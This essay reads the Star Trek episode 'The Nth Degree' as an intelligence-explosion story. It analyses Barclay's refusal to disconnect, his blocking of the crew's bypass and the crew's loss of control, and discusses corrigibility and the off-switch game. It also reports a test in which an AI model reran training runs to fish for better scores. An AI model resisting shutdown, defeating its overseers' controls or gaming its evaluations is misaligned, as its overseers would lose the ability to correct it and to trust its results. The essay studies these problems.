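# "The Nth Degree" (Star Trek: The Next Generation, 1991) as a story of an intelligence explosion

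## The episode, its makers and the idea of an intelligence explosion

"The Nth Degree" is the nineteenth episode of the fourth season of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, an American science-fiction television series about the crew of the starship Enterprise in the 24th century. Joe Menosky wrote it and Robert Legato directed it. TrekCore's *The Nth Degree* gives 1 April 1991 as the date of first broadcast, but local stations chose which evening to show the series, so many viewers saw the episode on another day that week. In the story, an alien device makes a shy engineer vastly more intelligent, he joins his mind to the ship's computer, and the crew can no longer stop him.

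That sequence resembles the "intelligence explosion", a familiar idea in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI). The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones, so that machine intelligence would far exceed ours. Menosky and his colleagues were making a story about a man, though, and the comparison with AI comes from later viewers.

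### The story in outline

Memory Alpha, a fan-written Star Trek encyclopaedia, recounts the plot. The Enterprise travels to the Argus Array, an unmanned space telescope that has stopped sending its data, and finds an alien probe beside it. A flash from the probe knocks out Lieutenant Reginald Barclay, who wakes up bolder and soon becomes cleverer than anyone aboard. When the telescope's reactors begin to overload and the ordinary controls prove too slow, he designs a neural scan interface, a device that connects his brain directly to the ship's computer, and shuts the reactors down with seconds to spare. Captain Jean-Luc Picard orders him to disconnect. Barclay refuses, explaining that his higher brain functions now run in the computer and that leaving it would kill him. The officers secretly try to take back control but fail. Barclay sends the ship more than 30,000 light years through a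 distortion in space to the centre of the galaxy. There the crew meet the probe's makers, the Cytherians, who explore by bringing other species to their home. The Cytherians prove friendly. They return Barclay to his old self, exchange knowledge with the crew for ten days and send the ship home.

### Barclay

Barclay had first appeared less than a year before the episode aired, in "Hollow Pursuits" (30 April 1990), as an engineer who struggles to speak in front of his superiors. He hides in the holodeck, a room on the ship that produces lifelike simulations, where he dominates copies of the officers who frighten him. Wesley Crusher, the ship's prodigy, calls him "Broccoli" behind his back. Sarah Higley, a professor at the University of Rochester, wrote that script because she thought the series had too little room for people who were not outstanding. Her Barclay was much nastier than the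 one on screen. The studio asked for a character whose stammer and lack of confidence shy viewers would relate to, and Dwight Schultz, a long-standing fan of the original *Star Trek*, played him that way.

"The Nth Degree" depends on that shyness, because Barclay's sudden ease shows the audience that something has happened to him long before anyone examines his brain. The opening, which ends with the probe's flash, shows him as he was before. At seven minutes and 21 seconds, it is one of the longest in the franchise. He plays the lead in a scene from *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Edmond Rostand's play about a brilliant talker who is ashamed of his nose. He is painful to watch, and the crew claps out of politeness. When he later rehearses another scene from the play, he moves his acting partner, the ship's doctor Beverly Crusher, to tears, and she forgets her lines.

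Barclay's shyness also makes the warning signs harder to spot, because his colleagues have been encouraging him to be more confident and the first symptoms look like the improvement they were hoping for. It gives Barclay a reason not to question the change, too. When Geordi La Forge, the chief engineer, wants to take him to sickbay, Barclay protests, "I've finally become the person I've always wanted to be," and asks whether they need to know why. La Forge thinks they do. TrekToday's *The Nth Degree*, a review, points out that some of Barclay's old habits survive the change, such as bursting out like an excited child when he has an original idea. The viewer therefore still sees the familiar Barclay, and probably trusts him for longer than they would trust a stranger.

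### How the episode came about

The writers had the premise before they chose Barclay for it. Michael Piller, who ran the writing staff, had put Barclay on a list of things to bring back for the fourth season, but nobody could find a story that justified his return. In an interview that Memory Alpha reproduces, the writer Brannon Braga remembered struggling with the problem for a year because the staff did not want "the nervous chap in the holodeck again". Menosky, who joined the staff that season, had an idea about a person who becomes superintelligent, and someone suggested that the person could be Barclay. Piller said that they still did not know at first what to do with the idea. He thought that the *Cyrano* scenes came from "Rick", presumably the executive producer Rick Berman, and called them "kind of a con on the audience".

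Menosky wrote the script as a homage to "Flowers for Algernon", Daniel Keyes's 1959 short story, which Keyes expanded into a novel in 1966. Its hero, Charlie Gordon, has an intellectual disability. Scientists perform an operation on him that has already made a laboratory mouse, Algernon, very clever. Charlie tells the story in progress reports, and his spelling and grammar improve as his intelligence grows. He soon overtakes the people who treated him. *The Rat Race* (Reactor, 2024), Ryan Berger's essay on enhanced intelligence in science fiction, retells the scene in which Charlie asks the project's leader about a new theory in an Indian journal. The professor has never heard of it, because nobody has translated it into English, and Charlie decides that the experts are frauds. His intelligence also leaves him lonelier than before. Then Algernon begins to decline. Charlie works out that he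 will lose his own intelligence too, and the misspellings of his first reports return in his last ones.

"The Nth Degree" follows the arc of *Flowers for Algernon* (a man rises above everyone he knows and comes down again) but drops the tragedy. Barclay does not decay. The Cytherians restore him, and he remembers what he did, if not quite how. For a comparison with AI, the more important difference is how much each man can affect. Charlie's intelligence changes his own life and his view of other people, and Berger remarks that the novel has "little to say about the wider implications of such a breakthrough". Charlie can humiliate a professor at a conference, but Barclay has joined himself to the computer that runs a starship's engines and the air supply for a thousand people. When a greatly enlarged mind controls that much equipment, it becomes urgent to ask who can still overrule it, a question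 Keyes did not need to raise.

The final draft of the script is dated 25 January 1991. Filming began on 28 January and ended on 5 February, with some insert shots on 22 February. Legato recalled constant revisions to the script, including its ending. He was a visual-effects supervisor as well as a director, and this shows most in the scenes where Barclay sits wired into the computer. Television crews normally added beams of light after filming, but Legato used real lasers and mirrors on the set so that the camera could move while the beams played on Schultz's head. He shot parts of the sequence at eight and six frames per second, far below the usual 24, and the crew lowered the voices to match. The script's references to science are mostly affectionate. Barclay debates physics with a simulated Albert Einstein, and the shuttle that carries him to the probe is named the Feynman, after the physicist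 Richard Feynman.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

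The loop in this argument is now called recursive self-improvement, a process in which a system uses its abilities to improve those same abilities, then uses the improved abilities to do so again. Good's machines do this by building successors, but a single system that rewrites its own workings would also fit the definition. In either case, the gain has to improve whatever produced it. A student who learns more each year from better teachers is improving, but not recursively, unless the student's progress is also what improves the teaching.

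Good's argument falls short of a proof, although James Barrat calls it "a simple and elegant proof" in an extract from his writing on AI that Gizmodo published. The word "unquestionably" is open to doubt, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines would then level off at about 21 percent better than the first, however many rounds followed. If every generation instead improved by 10 percent, fifty generations would multiply the starting level by more than a hundred. Both cases are compatible with Good's definition and his premise about design. Whether an explosion happens depends on whether the designers get better faster than the design problem gets harder, and its speed depends on how long each round takes.

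Later writers have made speed part of the term's meaning. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, uses "intelligence explosion" as a synonym for a "hard takeoff", a fast, radical change from human-level machines to far superior ones. Bess contrasts this with a slower path on which machines improve step by step and stay fairly stable. The idea has also moved from speculation to planning. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should already be preparing for the range of upheavals such an event would bring, as well as working to make AI systems safe.

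An intelligence explosion ends in superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch's interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quotes Bostrom's definition, which begins with the words "any intellect" and so covers enhanced humans such as Barclay, whose mind starts in a brain and moves into a computer. Good, by contrast, had machines in mind. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and thought that its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

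Good opens his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He adds that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. What Good covered with "docile" is now discussed in terms of corrigibility and loss of control. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let its overseers correct it or shut it down. Loss of control is a state in which the people responsible for a system can no longer correct it, direct it or switch it off. A corrigible system might be extremely powerful and still leave its overseers in charge. If a system is not corrigible, they have to rely on being able to force correction or shutdown on it, which becomes less likely as the system gets more intelligent.

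These ideas were older than the 1965 paper. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes Good's note that the paper grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. Good (1959) had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that an "explosion" would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and that it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of such ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, goes back further, to a 1951 lecture in which Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people and at some stage to take control. When "The Nth Degree" aired, the 1965 paper had been in print for 26 years, and Good had published its basic idea in 1959, the same year as Keyes's short story.

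### What kind of comparison this is

Menosky could have known of Good's idea. According to the biographical entry *Joe Menosky*, he had been a science editor and reporter at National Public Radio before he wrote for television. But in his recorded remarks, he never connects the episode with Good or with any forecasts about AI. The makers talked about Algernon, Schultz and how to bring Barclay back. One line of Barclay's dialogue echoes HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which suggests that someone had rogue machines in mind, if only as a joke.

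The Online Archive of California's *Finding Aid for the Joe Menosky papers* lists, among his television projects, D. F. Jones's *Colossus* novels, about a defence computer that takes over the world, along with handwritten notes. One of the items dates from 2000, and the novels are listed with a DVD of the film version, a format that did not exist in 1991. Menosky was evidently interested in a machine takeover at some point, but the files give no reason to think that he was while writing about Barclay.

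Reviewers have mostly read the episode as a story about a person. DeCandido (2012), in *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch*, praised it for giving Barclay everything he had always wanted and then taking it away. A listener commenting on the podcast Mission Log's *The Nth Degree* drew the moral that it is better for Barclay to build his own confidence than to take pride in what a probe gave him. Others come closer to the AI reading without making it. Tim Lynch Reviews' *The Nth Degree* observes that Barclay in effect becomes the Enterprise computer. James Hunt, in Den of Geek's *Revisiting Star Trek TNG*, praised the plot for following its idea all the way, to the point where the crew completely loses control and would have died in less benevolent circumstances.

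People who use *Star Trek* to explain the dangers of AI tend to choose episodes other than "The Nth Degree". Quillette's *The Apocalyptic Threat from Artificial Intelligence Isn’t Science Fiction* (2020) illustrates its case with "The Changeling" (1967), in which a damaged space probe destroys any life it considers imperfect. In *From Nomad to the EMH Doctor*, a panel talk on real and unreal threats from AI, Longo, Rubin and colleagues (2025) also discuss that episode, and they list 22 titles from across the franchise under the heading of AI gone rogue. Only three are from *The Next Generation*, and "The Nth Degree" is not among them. The closest to it on the list is "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), in which a machine that runs the Enterprise resists every attempt to turn it off. Leaving Barclay out is reasonable enough, since the panel was collecting artificial minds and he is a man with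 an altered brain.

Reading "The Nth Degree" as the story of an intelligence explosion is therefore an interpretation. It compares the mechanism in the story with the one in the theory, whatever Menosky intended, and it must take into account that Barclay starts out with human attachments and a conscience, which nobody had to design. There is also no evidence that the episode influenced people who study AI.

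## How Barclay's intelligence grows, and whether the growth feeds itself

Barclay and La Forge are both in the shuttle when the alien probe flashes, but only Barclay changes. La Forge is blind and sees through a VISOR, a device he wears over his eyes, which must have filtered out the light. The flash overloads Barclay's optic nerves, and he wakes up in sickbay. Good's machines become more intelligent through their own design work, but most of Barclay's growth starts with what the probe does to him.

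### Growth from the probe

The first sign of Barclay's growing intelligence is a minor suggestion, which a confident engineer might have made without any help from aliens. As Memory Alpha recounts it, Barclay tells Crusher that she would get one of his readings faster by switching her scanner to its global mode. She thinks this works only on computer circuits, not on human cells, but he insists.

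Then the probe chases the ship, and Barclay's next idea is much harder to explain away. He adjusts the ship's weapons before La Forge can ask him to. Then, without permission, he takes power from the engines and strengthens the shields by 300 percent, using an equation he has just thought up. The stronger shields let Picard fire torpedoes at a range where the explosion would otherwise have badly damaged the Enterprise, and the torpedoes destroy the probe. Barclay keeps getting cleverer after the probe is gone, so the flash must have started a process in his brain that no longer needs it.

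At a meeting about the Argus Array, La Forge expects the repair to take two or three weeks. Barclay proposes repairing all eighteen generators at once instead of one by one, which would require a new control system. Data, the ship's android officer, estimates that the preparation would take seven weeks. Barclay says he can do it in two days, about 25 times faster. This is the closest the episode comes to measuring how fast he thinks, but it is only a promise, and the array still needs repair when its reactors begin to overload.

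His abilities also broaden. His second *Cyrano* scene, which makes Crusher cry, depends on feeling and timing. Afterwards he makes a pass at Deanna Troi, the ship's counsellor, and she later admits to Picard that it was a good one. He spends that night on the holodeck arguing with the simulated Einstein about grand unification, the attempt to describe several of nature's basic forces with a single theory, and is late for a meeting he had called.

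La Forge then takes him to sickbay. Crusher finds that his brain is producing over 500 percent more neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. His corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, is so active that the halves seem to have fused. She cannot guess his IQ, but Barclay puts it at "somewhere between 1200 and 1450".

Neither number is a good measure of Barclay's intelligence. Modern IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15, so a score measures how rare a person's result is. About one person in 740 scores above 145. A score of 1,200 would be 73 standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to compare him with, so it can only mean that he is far off the scale. The neurotransmitter figure measures chemistry, and six times as much of a chemical need not produce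 six times as much thought. In a real brain, too much of some neurotransmitters, such as glutamate, kills nerve cells.

### The neural scan interface

Nothing Barclay has invented up to this point affects his own intelligence. The stronger shields protect the ship, and the control system is for the telescope. Even the physics, which might have taught him something, does not appear to change how well he thinks.

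That changes when the reactors overload. Barclay carries out La Forge's commands before La Forge can give them, but he still can't stop the overload. He now thinks fast enough, but he has to enter every command through a console. He goes to the holodeck and tells the computer to link the consoles to its main core through a neural scan interface. The computer replies that it has no such device on file. "No problem," he says, "here's how you build it." He shuts down the reactors, and when Picard asks the computer how it happened, Barclay's voice answers.

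Barclay's growth resembles recursive self-improvement because he uses his raised intelligence to design a device that raises it further. He builds the device to save the array and the ship, and never says he wants to become more intelligent. This fits a standard argument that a capable AI would improve itself whatever its goal, because more ability helps with almost any goal.

His higher brain functions then move into the computer, and La Forge can no longer tell the two apart. Barclay says he can conceive almost infinite possibilities and "fully explore each of them in a nanosecond". A nerve cell takes about a millisecond to fire, a million times longer. Nobody on board can check his claim, but if it is even roughly true, he is now thinking with the ship's hardware instead of nerve cells.

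For his growth to feed itself a second time, the enlarged Barclay would have to design a better computer, or a better mind to run on this one, and then use that improvement to make further ones. The script contains only hints of this. His hold on the ship grows by the second, and the beams over his head speed up, but spreading through an existing machine is different from improving it. He uses his new powers for space travel instead, and the distortion that carries the ship to the centre of the galaxy does not make him any more intelligent.

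Much of the gain from the interface also came from equipment other people had built. Barclay moved from a brain to a starship's computer, and he would need a bigger computer to repeat that jump. A viewer could count the interface and the move into the computer as two turns of the feedback loop, but one seems the better count because the second follows so directly from the first. Even that one may not be entirely his own, since the Cytherians changed him so that he would bring the ship to them and may have expected him to build something like the interface.

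### Three ways to grow

One turn is not enough to show whether a loop would run away, but simple mathematics can show what a longer series could look like. Suppose ability is a single number, I, which starts at 1, and the strength of the growth, k, is 0.1 a day. The table compares three rules for dI/dt, the rate at which ability rises.

| Rule | Ability after t days | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
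| Constant: dI/dt = k | 1 + kt | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.9 |
| Proportional: dI/dt = kI | e^(kt) | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.5 |
| Square: dI/dt = kI² | 1/(1 − kt) | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10 |

Under the constant rule, ability rises by the same amount every day, however able the mind already is, so the increase could come from something outside it. The other two rules contain feedback. With proportional growth, a mind that is twice as able improves twice as fast, so every doubling takes about seven days. With growth by the square, such a mind improves four times as fast. The first doubling then takes five days, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten days and ability becomes infinite on day 10. In reality, something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of energy or hardware, would interfere before then.

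These numbers are only illustrative, and the episode gives too little information to choose between the curves. Its figures are a percentage of shield strength, a saving in weeks, a chemical reading and an IQ, which have no common unit. The dates are also unreliable. The captain's log runs from stardate 44704.2, when the ship reaches the array, to 44721.9 at the end. That is about six and a half days by the series' rough convention of a thousand units to a year, but the crew's stay with the Cytherians alone lasts ten days.

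The three rules also give almost the same result after one day, so it would be hard to tell them apart from early measurements. Forecasters have the same problem with real AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists seven kinds of curve to fit to progress over time, including a straight line, a power law and an exponential. Curves that match the past reasonably well can still give very different forecasts.

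### Vinge's routes and Salib's objection

Two years after the episode aired, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). People might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up". Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Barclay takes the biological route first, then links his brain to the computer. Vinge called that sort of link intelligence amplification and thought it was probably an easier route than AI alone. Barclay manages it by himself in an emergency, but he could design the link only because the probe had already improved his brain.

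Barclay never worries about what the next version of himself will want. A machine in his position might, as the legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Salib starts from the usual reasons for people to fear AI more capable than themselves. A very capable system can have any goal, most goals give it reason to protect itself and gather resources, and it is hard to give a system exactly the goals one intends. He argues that these reasons apply equally to an AI considering whether to build a better AI.

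In one of Salib's examples, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the stronger one begins to dismantle the hardware the first one runs on. Giving the stronger AI the same goal may not help, because if each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two compete for the same material. Salib thinks an AI that rewrites its own code mostly faces the same difficulty.

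Salib thinks that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and making sure that the improved version keeps its goals. Salib expects AIs at about the human level to recognise the danger before they can solve it, and so predicts that progress will pause there for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". Competition might still push them to continue, but Salib suggests that AIs could agree to hold back more easily than people can.

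Barclay is surely clever enough to see the risk of improving himself, yet he goes ahead. He has a good excuse, because he has only seconds to act. He also seems to assume that the interface will leave him the same person, and Salib's argument gives a reason to check that assumption first. Soon afterwards he refuses a direct order from Picard, which is hard to imagine of the man who could barely get through his lines in the first *Cyrano* scene.

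Salib's argument applies less to AI in 2026, because companies decide whether to build the next model. A reluctant model would slow them only if it could refuse the work or do it badly without anyone noticing.

### The loop in 2026

AI companies pursue recursive self-improvement by trying to automate AI research, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published the most detailed outside look at one company's progress, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where it studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

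The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

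Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers to work far more than twice as fast. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace at which methods improve rises with the square root of labour, so labour has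 to speed up four to nine times. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a controlled trial in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had an AI, so the trial cannot confirm or refute a tenfold gain over working without one.

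How much AI has contributed to Anthropic's acceleration is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more computing power for experiments, and that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli is referring to the computing power used for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Ten times the labour alone would therefore multiply progress by about 3.5, and a tenfold increase in progress would require ten times the computing power as well. It is similarly unclear how much of the effect of Barclay's interface came from its clever design and how much from the enormous computer, because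 he gained both at once.

Even a large speed-up from AI does not show whether the loop feeds itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The loop feeds itself if progress would keep accelerating with computing power held fixed, which roughly depends on how steep the real curve is. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than expected and the other two slightly stronger. A shortage of computing power could still hold back the second stage, and Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

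Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are more confident in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and they expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI that bears more directly on whether AI can complete a turn alone. Epoch gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new training method. It compared the results with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable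 5 achieved no improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until they got a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better, but still fell short of it.

One invention is a narrow test, and Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement. But the result is compatible with METR's, because AI can make human researchers much faster while people still choose the important ideas and check the results. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers at Anthropic reported early signs of such contributions. The inflated results also show why the checking matters. Barclay also reported his two most impressive figures himself, his IQ and his nanosecond, but the crew had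 at least seen his shields hold.

Barclay thinks of the interface, designs it and benefits from it himself, all while a reactor is overloading. The loop at an AI company is spread over many people, models and computers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it had to examine, which includes two kinds of training, the computing power each uses, the scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. A model that helps with the research usually stays as it is, and the benefit goes to a successor that people still have to train and test. That makes each round of improvement slower than Barclay's, and it gives people chances to inspect the next model or decide against building it. Picard has no such chance, because he first learns of the interface when Barclay is already using it.

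## How the crew loses control of the ship

The crew has its easiest chance to stop Barclay when he leaves sickbay with his brain transformed, because a locked door would still hold him. The senior officers meet to discuss him, and William Riker, the first officer, suggests confining him to his quarters. Picard asks whether Barclay has done anything threatening, and Troi can report nothing worse than a pass he made at her. The crew also needs Barclay to repair the Argus Array, so Picard lets him carry on.

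### The options run out

Den of Geek writes of that meeting, "Bad call, everyone," since Barclay takes over the computer almost immediately afterwards. The mistake was harder to see at the time. DeCandido, in his *Star Trek* rewatch, wonders whether you can lock somebody up for being too smart. Barclay's one serious breach of discipline, strengthening the shields without permission, had also saved the ship. When he apologised to La Forge for overstepping his authority, La Forge quietly told him not to mention it.

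Picard had options between confinement and full duty, such as keeping Barclay on the repair but limiting which systems he could use. One of DeCandido's readers calls it a huge security breach that anyone can control the ship from the holodeck. But a limit strict enough to keep Barclay from building the neural scan interface might also have prevented the rescue that followed.

When the array's reactors begin to fail, the crew have about ten minutes before an explosion that would also destroy the Enterprise. According to Memory Alpha, Barclay locks the bridge out of the computer while repairing the reactors. Picard has no chance to accept the rescue but refuse the takeover, because he learns of them only after Barclay has done both.

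Picard is still captain, but when he orders Barclay to disconnect, Barclay replies, "I'm afraid I can't do that, sir," and explains that leaving the computer would kill him. An hour earlier, stopping Barclay would only have restricted his freedom, but now, if he is right, he would die. Nobody can check, because La Forge cannot tell where the computer ends and Barclay begins. A mind that only wanted to stay connected would also have reason to make this claim. Barclay probably believes what he says, and he later comes out alive, though only after the ship has reached the Cytherians.

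The officers hold their next meeting in the observation lounge, after La Forge has disconnected the room's audio and visual sensors. Picard does not want to hurt Barclay but will not leave him in total control of the ship, so he decides to get him out of the computer by any means necessary. Under the first plan, La Forge will install a bypass that gives the crew back control of the engines, so that they can reach the nearest starbase with Barclay still alive in the computer. But this will take time, and Barclay's hold on the ship grows every second.

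La Forge crawls into a maintenance tunnel to do the work. When Barclay asks why he is there, La Forge lies and says he is running a routine diagnostic. They talk about the change in Barclay, which Barclay considers a gift and means to use to do more for humanity. He is already looking for new ways to travel through space, and soon he starts using the ship's engines to create the distortion. Picard orders him to stop, but Barclay says he would rather not.

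DeCandido counts this as Barclay's first act of insubordination, although he has already refused to disconnect, presumably because Barclay said he was unable to obey that earlier order but could have obeyed this one. Picard's orders had worked only as long as Barclay accepted them, and after this refusal the crew have to persuade or force him.

Troi goes to the holodeck to try persuasion, and tells Barclay that he has frightened the whole crew. He compares them to young children who are scared of the world, and begs her to trust him. TrekToday's review praises Troi in this scene because she wants to restore Picard's command without harming Barclay, and seems sure that he means well. But she has nothing to bargain with, since Barclay no longer needs the crew's help or permission. She warns him that Picard will do everything he can to stop him, and leaves.

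La Forge is ready to install the bypass when Barclay says over the intercom that it is too late because he has blocked it. Barclay then cuts off communication with the bridge. Picard resorts to force, sending Worf, the security chief, and two officers to the holodeck to disconnect Barclay, regardless of what it does to him. Barclay tells Worf that he will not take the attempt personally. A force field stops their phaser fire, and seconds later the ship enters the distortion.

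After the takeover, the crew make sensible decisions, but none of them affects where the ship goes. One viewer, commenting on DeCandido's piece, complained that the story is hollow because everything after the shuttle trip would have turned out the same if the rest of the crew had done nothing. That may be a fault in a drama, but it fairly describes loss of control. Confining Barclay might have worked, but when Riker suggested it, the officers had very little evidence that they needed to.

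### HAL 9000

Viewers in 1991 already knew a story about a ship's computer that refused orders. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts begin to doubt HAL and shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it. They switch off the sound so that HAL can't hear them, but it reads their lips through the window. HAL kills one of them and three colleagues in hibernation. When the survivor, Dave Bowman, asks to be let back into the ship, HAL tells him, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

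Tim Lynch, in *Lynch's Spoiler Review* (1991), jokingly retitled the episode "Flowers for HALgernon". He pointed to Barclay's refusal, which he thought lacked only a "Jean-Luc" at the end, and to the scene in which La Forge removes the sensors from the lounge. La Forge takes out the cameras as well as the microphones, so he avoids the mistake the astronauts make in *2001*. One of DeCandido's readers argued that the whole plot is that of *2001*, since an alien device changes human beings and sends them through space to meet its makers.

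But Barclay behaves very differently from HAL. He kills nobody, and TrekToday's review points out that he could have given La Forge an electric shock or locked Picard in his quarters. Doux Reviews' *Star Trek The Next Generation* concludes that nothing he does is especially wrong, even though he directly disobeys Picard's orders. He is also open about what he is doing, telling La Forge his plans and announcing that he has blocked the bypass, while the officers trying to stop him hold secret meetings and lie.

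Yet Bowman manages to switch HAL off by getting back into the ship and removing its memory units one by one while it pleads with him. Barclay is much kinder than HAL, and his good intentions make him less dangerous to the Enterprise crew, but they don't make him easier to control, and the crew have no way to disconnect him.

### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four minimum requirements for a corrigible AI system. It should tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it should preserve its programmers' ability to correct it, even when it rewrites itself or builds new systems.

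Barclay does reasonably well on honesty and fails the other three. He refuses to leave the computer, and he blocks the bypass he should be helping La Forge install. He also fails to preserve the crew's control when he changes himself. A locked door would have stopped him when he was in sickbay, but it can't stop a mind that runs in the ship's computer. Barclay built the interface to make an emergency repair, not to escape, but as a side effect the crew lost their best means of control.

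Soares and colleagues argue that a system would resist correction by default, because almost any goal gives it a reason to stay switched on and to keep that goal. Barclay says disconnecting would kill him, but he would have had a reason to refuse even if it were safe, because it would have ended his journey.

The obvious remedy, rewarding a machine for shutting down when someone presses a button, is difficult to get right, as Soares and colleagues show. If the reward is too small, the machine has a reason to keep people from pressing the button, and if it is too large, the machine has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. The designers can try to balance the two by giving the machine a reward for shutting down equal to the value it could have expected if the button had stayed unpressed, so that it expects the same value either way.

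This removes the simplest reasons to interfere but creates a strange new one. Suppose the machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it averages 5 points by just watching. Now suppose it builds an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the machine gets 10 points, so the balancing rule also gives it 10 points after tails. The machine therefore raises its expected score from 5 points to 10 by arranging its own shutdown whenever the coin lands tails.

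The balanced machine also has no reason to make other machines obedient. If it wrote the software for construction machines, it would not accept even a slight inconvenience to ensure that they stopped when someone pressed the button. Soares and colleagues left this problem unsolved.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes a different approach, modeling a machine that tries to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. The machine can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the machine off.

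Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for the human to decide, a well-informed human would allow the action only when it was good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The machine therefore does best by leaving its off switch alone, because the human knows whether the action is good and the machine does not.

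The result changes as the machine becomes more confident and the human less reliable. In the last column of the table, the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
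| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

A machine that is certain of +10 gains nothing by waiting for a human who never errs, and waiting lowers its expected payoff if the human can make mistakes. If the human errs one time in ten, acting at once becomes the better choice once the machine is just under 95 percent confident.

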